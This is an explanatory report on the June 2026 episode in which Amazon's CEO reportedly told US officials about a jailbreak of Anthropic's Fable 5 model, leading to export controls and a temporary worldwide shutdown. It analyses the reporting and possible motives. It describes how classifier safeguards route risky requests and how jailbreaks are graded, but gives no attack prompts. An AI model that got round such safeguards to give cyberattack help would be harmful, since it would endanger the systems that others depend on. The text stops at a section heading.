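# Why did Amazon's Andy Jassy raise concerns about Anthropic's Mythos models with the Trump administration?

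## The companies, the models and the events of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States government placed export controls on two artificial intelligence (AI) models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. Within hours Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. A day earlier Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on one of the models. Nobody has publicly established why he did so.

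Amazon is an online retailer that also owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and software over the internet. Jassy ran AWS before becoming Amazon's chief executive in 2021. Anthropic develops large language models, which answer written requests with text or computer code, and sells them under the name Claude. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of its founders. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and it had filed to list its shares, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an account in the business magazine Fortune.

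Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Through AWS, it is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, and it resells the Claude models to AWS customers.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not put it on general sale. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that run or defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon was one of the first twelve organisations in the programme.

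Anthropic released two successors on 9 June. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 as an upgrade, and Fable 5 went on sale to everybody. Anthropic's launch announcement described them as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, chiefly the classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask of Fable 5. When a request looks like hacking, or like hazardous biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early figures. In the rest, Fable 5 customers were in effect getting the performance of Mythos 5. The public release therefore depended on the safeguards working.

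A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards and gets help its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak takes the user only into that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of them. Before the launch, no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic warned at the time that preventing them completely was probably impossible. It later classed Amazon's finding as minor, but administration officials did not see it that way in June.

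### From the launch to the shutdown, 9 to 12 June

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and had met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test the model and had approved its release.

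Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a jailbreak. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-assisted attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Other accounts differ on who approached whom.

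Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that Bessent then held an emergency meeting with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official described taking Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, after which officials felt they had "proof".

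An administration official and a source at Anthropic gave Axios different accounts of Friday 12 June. The official said the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source said the company received a call at 1pm, Washington time, giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, telephoned Amodei that day at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. He did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

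According to Axios' timings, the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30pm, with the models still running. Anthropic recorded receiving the export control order later, at 5:21pm. The order took effect immediately, and users had lost access by about 10pm. Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), mistakenly treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order.

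### Why an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, quotes that wording. Breach would bring criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

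Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The order applied to people in the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, giving a foreign person in the United States access to controlled technology or source code counts as an export to that person's home country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* explains that a company ordinarily needs a licence for this only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement for every destination,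 so it covered every foreign nationality.

The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), or people with refugee or asylum status. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5, but a Canadian colleague with a green card would not.

Many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad and needed the models for their work, and the directive expressly covered the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

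Customers' nationality was even harder to check. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The R Street Institute, a think tank, observed that nobody signing up for a cloud AI service has to state a nationality, and a cheap commercial service can disguise a user's location. Even an accurate location would not have helped much, because it cannot distinguish a citizen in Chicago from a visiting student there. Many requests do not come from an identifiable person, because businesses build Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a foreign employee who used such a tool could also be receiving a deemed export. Facing penalties for non-compliance and given no grace period, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left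 its other models running.

The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as users abroad. Its terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving citizens and permanent residents, but the company could not identify them, so Americans at home lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. The order thus brought about the complete withdrawal that officials had asked for that afternoon and failed to get. News coverage often described the order, inaccurately, as a ban on foreign access. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, opened with that phrase and gave the full scope further down.

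It is unclear whether the order was lawful. The Commerce Department had never before used its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. People who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the model stays on the computers it runs on. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head,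 Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one.

### The talks and the return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff were in contact with officials almost every day from 12 June. The main dates after the shutdown were these:

- 14 June: senior Anthropic engineers arrived in Washington. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.
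- 15 June: Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
- 16 June: that round of talks ended with the controls still in place.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
- 26 June: Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under restriction.
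- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers of AWS and the other cloud companies got it back soon afterwards, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, helped lead the negotiations and met Lutnick in person. Amodei kept his distance, which helped reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg in a story that Fortune (2026) carried. The administration and the company had already been fighting since early in the year over military use of Anthropic's models.

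The settlement had a technical part and a political part. For the technical part, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the model that went back on sale in July was about as safe as the one the government had stopped in June.

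*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic agreed to do, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The company would look for security risks and address them before others raised them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for testing and research. It has since released two successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

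Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon stepped back after the dispute began and, as of 18 June, was leaving the negotiations to Anthropic and the government. Amazon and Anthropic continued to work together. By the end of the month, Anthropic had named Amazon among the partners that helped it review the evidence, and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

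## Gizmodo's question: petty, vindictive or pragmatic?

By 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the press had reported Jassy's part in it. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown that shut down Anthropic’s most* (2026) summarised the Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo, a technology news and commentary site, later relied on. Axios wrote on the same day that the episode raised questions about why a major investor in Anthropic would strike "such a disruptive blow" against it.

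Other outlets soon took up the question. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, thought the affair left Amazon in an awkward position. On 15 June The Information, the technology publication that ran *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, spent almost nine minutes of its daily show on why Jassy had raised concerns. TheStreet (2026), a financial news site, treated the episode as something milder than a feud, a breakdown of agreement about safety between "two companies that need each other to succeed".

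Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, and it credited those calls, along with Amazon's, with bringing about the shutdown. It did not name the companies or describe what they told officials. An explanation specific to Amazon, such as a grudge between it and Anthropic, could still account for Jassy's call but not for the others.

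### The article and its argument

Gizmodo published AJ Dellinger's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* on Monday 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Dellinger gave three possible answers in the subheading: "Petty, vindictive, or pragmatic?" The article does not repeat or define these words, and Dellinger does not choose between them.

It is a short commentary without new reporting. Dellinger took the account of Jassy's warning from the Wall Street Journal, and took from The Information the claim that Anthropic has a habit of partnering with companies and then courting their rivals. The argument is conversational, but it comes down to these steps:

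1. Amazon has put billions of dollars into Anthropic since 2023.
2. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and an investor would normally want it to do well. Helping to get its best public model withdrawn therefore looks irrational.
3. Anthropic took more of Amazon's money in April 2026, and within a month it had reportedly made large computing deals with Google and SpaceX.
4. Google competes with Amazon in cloud computing and AI chips, so the Google deal in particular may have annoyed Amazon.
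5. Amazon is developing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic markets its newest models for much the same work.
6. Jassy's report to the government may therefore have been a "warning shot", reminding Anthropic "who's paying for dinner".

Gizmodo reports that Amazon invested "another $25 billion" in April, but according to GeekWire up to $20 billion of that was only planned, so Amazon had yet to pay most of it. Dellinger also makes the common mistake of treating the order as a ban on users abroad. Neither mistake does much damage to the argument. A bigger problem is Dellinger's own remark that the stake is "a drop in the bucket" beside Amazon's market value. If that is right, hurting Anthropic would have cost Amazon relatively little, and Amazon's behavior is less puzzling.

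The main weakness is that Dellinger infers Jassy's state of mind from the business dealings. He writes that "a clearer picture" of the reason is emerging, but then lists things Amazon had cause to dislike, without evidence that Jassy was thinking about any of them on 11 June. Large companies often have reasons to be annoyed with their partners and do not usually respond by going to the Treasury Secretary, so a reason for annoyance is weak evidence on its own. It would be stronger evidence if somebody who had dealt with Jassy that week described him as angry about the Google deal, or if Amazon had threatened Anthropic beforehand.

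The "warning shot" is also an odd fit for what happened. Somebody who fires a warning shot aims to miss, and wants the target to know who fired and what to stop doing. But Jassy spoke to officials in private, and neither Dellinger nor Herrera and Nolan report any message from Amazon to Anthropic about taking its business elsewhere. The shot also didn't miss, since Anthropic lost its two best models for days. The idea works better if Jassy expected a much milder government response, but then he was not trying to do the damage that the headline attributes to him.

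Dellinger concedes that Amazon has no real reason to see Anthropic as a rival, and that trying to cripple it for competitive purposes "doesn't make much sense". Dellinger also doubts that Amazon expected to break into the market for security agents by blocking Anthropic "for a little while". These concessions make resentment, or a wish for leverage over a partner, the likelier motive, although the discussion of security agents partly reintroduces competition as a motive.

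Dellinger also reports Anthropic's reply that the technique found only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and adds that people can jailbreak almost any large language model. Both points are about how dangerous the finding was, so they affect the question of motive only indirectly. The less serious the finding, the stranger it looks for Jassy to take it to a cabinet member. But how strange it was depends on how serious Jassy believed the finding to be, which Anthropic's assessment cannot show.

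### What Fortune had already reported

Dellinger's article omits details that had already been reported. Herrera and Nolan published their reconstruction in Fortune on the evening of Thursday 18 June, more than three and a half days before the Gizmodo piece. They wrote that the affair started "almost by accident", on the call about another subject, and that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic of the finding. They also reported that Jassy stressed to Bessent his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models (the most capable ones), including those from other laboratories.

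Gizmodo's article includes none of this. It also omits Amazon's public statement, which Axios had reported on 13 June, that governments quite often seek the company's advice on security risks.

These details make a planned attack on Anthropic somewhat less likely. Someone planning one would have had little reason to let Anthropic know about the flaw, or to tell Bessent that models from Anthropic's competitors were worrying too. But the details do not settle why Jassy spoke up. The sources who described the call were close to Amazon and may well have wanted to make the company look good, and it is easy to profess a general worry about frontier models.

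### What the headline takes for granted

To kneecap someone, literally to shoot them in the knee, is to cripple them on purpose. A child tattles by telling an adult about another child's misbehaviour, usually to get that child into trouble. A reader who accepts the question "Why would Amazon's CEO try to kneecap Anthropic?" has already accepted that he was trying to, and only his reason remains open.

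Under this headline, even "pragmatic", the most charitable-sounding of the three suggested answers, can only mean that Jassy deliberately harmed Anthropic because it was good for business. The phrase "to Trump" is also an exaggeration. In the body of Gizmodo's article, Jassy takes his concerns to Bessent and other officials, and Dellinger does not report any conversation with the president.

A more neutral question would be why Jassy told officials about the jailbreak. It allows for answers that the headline rules out: officials may have asked, the subject may have come up, or he may have been alarmed. It also separates his report from its consequences. If the accounts are right, Jassy meant to tell officials, but he may have wanted the shutdown, foreseen it without wanting it, or not foreseen it at all.

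Other outlets used different verbs. The Information wrote that Jassy "raised concerns", which implies nothing about his purpose. The Next Web wrote that he "reportedly" triggered the crackdown, a claim about cause rather than intent. But the harsher framing was already in use. TechNews' *川普政府全面封殺 Anthropic 頂尖 AI 外國用戶，竟是亞馬遜去告密* (2026), which ran on a Taiwanese technology site on 14 June, says in its headline that Amazon, of all companies, informed on Anthropic. The article's web address calls Jassy "the snitch" in English. Gizmodo used the same noun a week after its first article, in *Anthropic Puts the Squeeze on Snitch Amazon CEO* (2026).

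One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others were sorry never to have had a chance to use Fable 5. This is one engineer's account, and nothing in it suggests that the people joking knew what Jassy had been thinking. "Snitch" is also a weaker charge than "kneecap", because it implies disloyalty, and a person can be disloyal by reporting something true and serious for good reasons. The jokes show that some employees found it strange for Amazon to report a partner to the government, but they aren't evidence that Jassy wanted to hurt Anthropic.

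### Making the three words testable

Since Dellinger leaves the words undefined, they need definitions that evidence could support or undermine. The following are close to their ordinary meanings.

| Word | Meaning here | What would point to it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty | Responding to a slight out of all proportion | A recent, minor snub that Jassy resented, and a response far more severe than the finding called for | A grievance that was serious in itself, or a report in keeping with the danger as Jassy understood it |
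| Vindictive | Wanting to harm Anthropic in return for harm to Amazon | Jassy exaggerating the finding, asking officials to punish Anthropic, or resisting the return of its models | Amazon giving Anthropic early notice of the flaw, or helping it to get the models back |
| Pragmatic | Serving Amazon's interests without ill will | A benefit to Amazon that Jassy could foresee, and signs that he would have done the same to a company he had no quarrel with | No plausible benefit, or a foreseeable loss larger than the gain |

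"Petty" is hard to apply to the grievances in Gizmodo's article. The reported Google commitment was worth $200 billion, and losing business on that scale to a competitor is more than a slight. If Jassy acted out of anger about it, "vindictive" would be the better word. "Petty" would suit a smaller complaint, such as a personal snub from Amodei, but Dellinger does not mention one.

An act can also be petty, vindictive and pragmatic at once. A chief executive might resent a partner, enjoy seeing it in trouble and expect better terms from it afterwards. Dellinger's "warning shot" mixes motives like these. The remark about who is paying for dinner sounds like wounded pride, but such a reminder helps Amazon if it makes Anthropic more careful about where it spends its money. The article's conclusion therefore does not answer the question beneath its headline.

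Gizmodo's three motives are easier to weigh against the evidence if they are regrouped. Pettiness and vindictiveness both require Jassy to have resented how Anthropic had treated Amazon, so they can be combined as the grievance explanation. Pragmatism covers two separate explanations. The competition explanation is that Jassy wanted commercial advantage or bargaining power over Anthropic, and it would need evidence that Amazon stood to gain from a weaker or more compliant Anthropic. The government-relations explanation is that he wanted to protect Amazon's standing with the US government, whether or not this hurt Anthropic. It would need evidence that Amazon stood to lose by keeping quiet, and if it is right, we would expect Jassy to have made the same call about any other company's model.

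Gizmodo's list leaves out the security explanation, that Jassy reported the finding because he thought it was dangerous. This explanation would gain support if Jassy had good reason to trust his researchers' assessment, if he asked officials for a repair and not a ban, and if he worried about similar abilities in other companies' models. He could have been sincere and still mistaken about how serious the jailbreak was. The explanation is also compatible with self-interest, because AWS runs other organisations' systems and attacks on those customers would be bad for Amazon, so evidence that Amazon benefited from the report would not show that Jassy's concern was false.

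The idea of telling the government may not have started with Jassy. Nolan relayed a Politico report on 14 June in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. If officials did ask, "tattling" would be the wrong word for Jassy's answer, because his alternative was to withhold a security finding from a government that wanted to know about it.

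## What Jassy reportedly said, and whether he sought a ban

Reporters disagree about several details of Jassy's conversations with the government, including whether officials asked Amazon for its view of Fable 5. To tell which disagreements matter, it helps to separate what Jassy did, what happened as a result, and what he wanted or expected.

Jassy's motive should be judged by what he did and what he expected to happen. Anthropic's loss of its two best models is weak evidence that he meant to do it serious damage, though most commentators have relied on it. Other people were involved between his report and the shutdown, and they had their own reasons.

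### The accounts of the call

The Information broke the story on Saturday 13 June. The Wall Street Journal published a longer version the same day, which Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models* quotes at length. Reuters had a single source for its story, which Arab News ran as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Semafor's Albergotti (2026) cited somebody close to the White House in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Politico and Fortune followed with versions from people who knew Amazon's side. Axios has published three differing accounts, the second of which is *They screwed us* (2026).

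| Outlet | Source, as the outlet described it | How the finding reached the government |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, via GeekWire | Two people familiar with the conversations | Jassy had calls with senior officials |
| Wall Street Journal, via Slashdot | People familiar with the matter | Jassy told Bessent and other officials |
| Reuters, via Arab News | One person familiar with the matter | Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns |
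| Semafor, by Albergotti | A person close to the White House | Amazon informed the government, and Jassy was in contact with officials |
| Axios, 13 June | Sources familiar | Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report |
| Politico, via Nolan | A source familiar with Amazon's discussions | The government asked Amazon for feedback on the model |
| Axios, 15 June | None given for this point | Jassy called Bessent |
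| Fortune, by Herrera and Nolan | Two sources familiar with Amazon | Jassy mentioned the finding on a call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent |
| Axios, 3 July | A separate source familiar | Bessent was the first official to hear of it |

None of these outlets named a source, and the same few people may have talked to several reporters, so the number of outlets makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Almost all of them report that Jassy was personally in touch with senior officials about the security of Anthropic's models shortly before the order, but they differ on how the conversation began.

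In Axios' first version, Amazon took the initiative. If that is right, somebody at the company decided beforehand to take the finding to the government, and we would want to know why. Fortune's version makes a planned campaign less likely, but in it Jassy still chose to bring up the jailbreak and then to follow the officials' suggestion to speak to Bessent. Somebody hoping for a chance to hurt Anthropic could have done the same. Politico's version is the easiest to explain without ill will, because in it Amazon was answering a request.

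These versions could all be partly true. Officials might have asked Amazon's security staff for feedback, Jassy might have passed on the result when he happened to be speaking to the White House, and Amazon might have sent the written report that evening. No outlet has reported that whole sequence, and it would not resolve who heard about the jailbreak first. In Fortune's account, the White House officials on the earlier call heard before Bessent did, but Axios' July source said Bessent heard first.

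That last conflict matters for judging Jassy's intent, because Bessent was already alarmed about Mythos. If Jassy went straight to Bessent, he may have picked the official most likely to react strongly. If other officials sent him there, we can infer little about his intent from the choice of Bessent.

The public statements don't establish who approached whom, either. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, wrote on X that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. He did not name Amazon, but his wording suggests that it volunteered the finding. Amazon's spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", which suggests that officials asked. Amazon looks less disloyal if the government approached it, while the government looks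 less as if it was seeking a reason to act against Anthropic if Amazon came forward on its own.

### What he told officials

According to The Wall Street Journal, Jassy told officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide information that it should have withheld and that could help with cyberattacks.

Administration officials later used stronger language. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of Anthropic's more advanced model. Nobody has reported Jassy saying that. An outside expert who read Amazon's report thought the government's response went far beyond its contents, so any exaggeration may have been added after Jassy spoke. If Jassy himself had overstated a partner's flaw to a cabinet member, he would look much more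 like someone trying to do harm.

The best evidence that Jassy was not seeking a ban is that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic and that he told Bessent he worried about all frontier models. Herrera and Nolan do not say who told them about the notice, but the source was probably close to Amazon, as their sources for the call were.

Anthropic has partly corroborated the claim that Amazon notified it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic therefore had a report by Friday evening, but the statement does not say who sent the report or when.

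Fable 5 came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday, so even if Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first, Anthropic had at most two days to study and fix it. No outlet has reported that Amazon warned Anthropic it was about to tell the government. Such a warning would be better evidence of goodwill than a routine report of a flaw, because it would have given Amodei the chance to call Bessent himself.

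Jassy's worry about other laboratories' models had no visible effect on what the government did. An administration official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none of them exceeded the standard that Mythos had set. Perhaps Bessent heard Jassy's general point but cared only about the specific one, or perhaps Jassy spent less time on the general point than people at Amazon remember.

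### Whether he asked for a ban

No published account describes Jassy asking for a ban, an export control or any other action against Anthropic. According to the Journal, the officials came up with the remedy themselves. They held a meeting, had security researchers test Amazon's claims, and asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerabilities or take the model down. They then decided that blocking foreign access was the most direct way to deal with the risk. A senior White House official said Trump approved the plan despite reservations about holding back innovation.

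Lutnick, at least, wanted the models offline. When Amodei received the order on Friday evening, he realised it would in effect force Anthropic to take them down, and he called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, Axios reported.

Nobody has reported that Jassy asked for the model to be withdrawn. Amazon's people would have left out such a request, but officials had less reason to. They spent the following days defending an unpopular order, and it would have helped them to say that one of Anthropic's main investors wanted the model withdrawn. Sacks cited the trusted partner as the source of the jailbreak but not as a supporter of the remedy. The officials' silence makes it somewhat more likely that Jassy never asked, though they might also have been protecting a company that they wanted to keep hearing from.

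Nobody has reported him asking for leniency either. If Jassy had urged officials to give Anthropic time to repair the safeguards, the people who spoke to Fortune on Amazon's side would have had good reason to mention it, but Herrera and Nolan do not report it. According to the available accounts, he described a problem and left the response to the government. He may still have wanted a ban, since he might not have needed to ask for one if the officials were already inclined to act.

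### The other causes of the order

The government had other reasons to restrict Anthropic's models, and some of them predated the launch of Fable 5.

**Other companies.** Axios counted at least five callers besides Amazon, but other outlets have repeated the count differently. GeekWire took Axios to mean that Amazon was one of the five, while The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counted six in all. Fox Business reported that all six had found the workaround while testing the release, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's understanding that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other five may have been passing on Amazon's finding or expressing a more general worry.

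Six companies are unlikely to have contacted officials independently within one evening and the following morning. News of Amazon's finding could have spread among them, or officials could have been asking companies for their opinions, which would fit Politico's account of how Amazon came to give its own. It is impossible to tell without the companies' names, but either explanation would make Jassy's call look less like a private quarrel.

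According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing the administration for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, the idea did not come from Jassy, and officials already had a plan when he called.

Some weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos Preview, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) dates the Post's report on this to 15 June.

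The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls when it learned of the company's access. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut the company off without any such threat. The two sides still agree that the government objected and that Anthropic complied.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* describes Amazon's finding as the last straw for an administration that already had its directive "locked and loaded". It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, which is a fair reason for caution because the Post's story moved some of the responsibility from Amazon to Anthropic. But the White House gave Axios its own account of the earlier threat, so the Post is not the only source for this part of the story.

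Albergotti had reported two days earlier that the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This may be a vaguer version of the Korean story. Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. According to Nolan, Albergotti's report said the group had used the same jailbreak Amazon found. That would make Jassy's warning look far more urgent, but Albergotti's updated article does not include that claim.

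**Anthropic's response on 12 June.** According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". Another said that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, the order "would have never happened". Fox Business reported that officials had told the company Fable 5 would be the first test of a recent executive order on AI, and that they felt the company was not taking the test seriously.

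A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat, but the source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Much of the two accounts is compatible. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, argued the point and kept the models running, and officials could have taken that as a refusal. Both sides also had an interest in their version, since officials were justifying the order and Anthropic was trying to reverse it. But if the administration's account is even roughly right, the order depended on how Amodei handled Friday's calls, which Jassy did not control.

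An official gave a further reason on the night of the order, before the press had reported Amazon's part in it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes the official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Fixing one jailbreak would not have met that condition, so at least some officials seem to have been worried about the release of a model this capable, regardless of what Amazon had found.

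At a congressional hearing, which the website Legis1 dated to 14 July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, about the report that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself, S&P Global reported.

Kessler had good reason to say this, because an order based on a call from a rival or investor would be embarrassing and perhaps easier to challenge. His answer also doesn't rule out that the call prompted the evaluation, as the Journal's account implies. Most likely, Jassy's report determined when the government acted, and the earlier disputes and Friday's argument strongly influenced how harshly it acted.

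### What he could have foreseen

If Jassy knew that his report would probably take Fable 5 off the market, he must at least have been willing to accept that. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls. They thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, which had been in the news for months.

He could also have known that Bessent was likely to act on such concerns. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), published three weeks before the call, reported that the Treasury Secretary was privately alarmed at the government's slow progress on AI and thought a senior White House cyber official was not moving quickly enough.

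The particular outcome was much harder to predict. The government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Neither its earlier threat against Anthropic nor the National Security Agency's lobbying was public until after the shutdown. Jassy might have heard of either, since technology executives regularly talked to the administration about powerful models, but there is no evidence that he did. He would also have had to predict that Anthropic would resist, that Lutnick would write an order covering every foreign national, and that the company would be unable to tell who was foreign.

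Jassy probably expected officials to press Anthropic, perhaps hard, to fix its safeguards, and he may have thought a temporary withdrawal possible. He is much less likely to have expected both models to disappear worldwide by the following night, and anyone aiming for that would have had to rely on many decisions by other people. This weakens the case for deliberate sabotage more than the case that he wanted to cause Anthropic some lesser trouble, since a stern call from the Treasury Secretary would have been enough for that.

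### What Amazon and the participants have said publicly

Amazon's only known public explanation is the short statement about governments seeking its counsel. In it, Amazon described itself as a leading cloud provider with many public and private customers, and said it does not share the details of such discussions. Amazon gave the statement to several outlets over the weekend and repeated it to GeekWire on Monday 15 June. Because it describes only what governments generally do, it does not confirm that this government asked about this model, or even that Jassy spoke to anyone. Reuters noted that Amazon had not confirmed any talks.

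The spokesperson also pointed reporters to a notice that the shutdown had affected AWS's own platform, according to The Next Web (2026). This was presumably meant to remind them that the order had hurt Amazon too. Amazon did not reply when S&P Global asked for comment on the July hearing.

As of December 2026, Jassy, Bessent and Amodei appear not to have commented publicly on the call, although an analyst may have asked Jassy about it on one of Amazon's quarterly earnings calls. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown did not mention Amazon. According to unnamed officials cited in the press, Bessent rebuked Amodei on 12 June, but over Anthropic's response rather than what Jassy had said.

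Amazon's conduct after the order is slightly more informative than its statement. It stayed out of the negotiations in the first week, and no outlet has reported that it lobbied to keep the models offline. If Amazon had wanted to punish Anthropic, it could have used those days to tell officials that the safeguards were still inadequate. But no outlet has reported that it spoke up for its partner either, and keeping quiet was also the safest course once its role had become news.

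## What Amazon stood to lose

Commentators found Jassy's report puzzling because it put Amazon's own money at risk. Amazon and Anthropic have since published financial filings that show the amount, which was far more than the coverage in June suggested.

### The size of the holding

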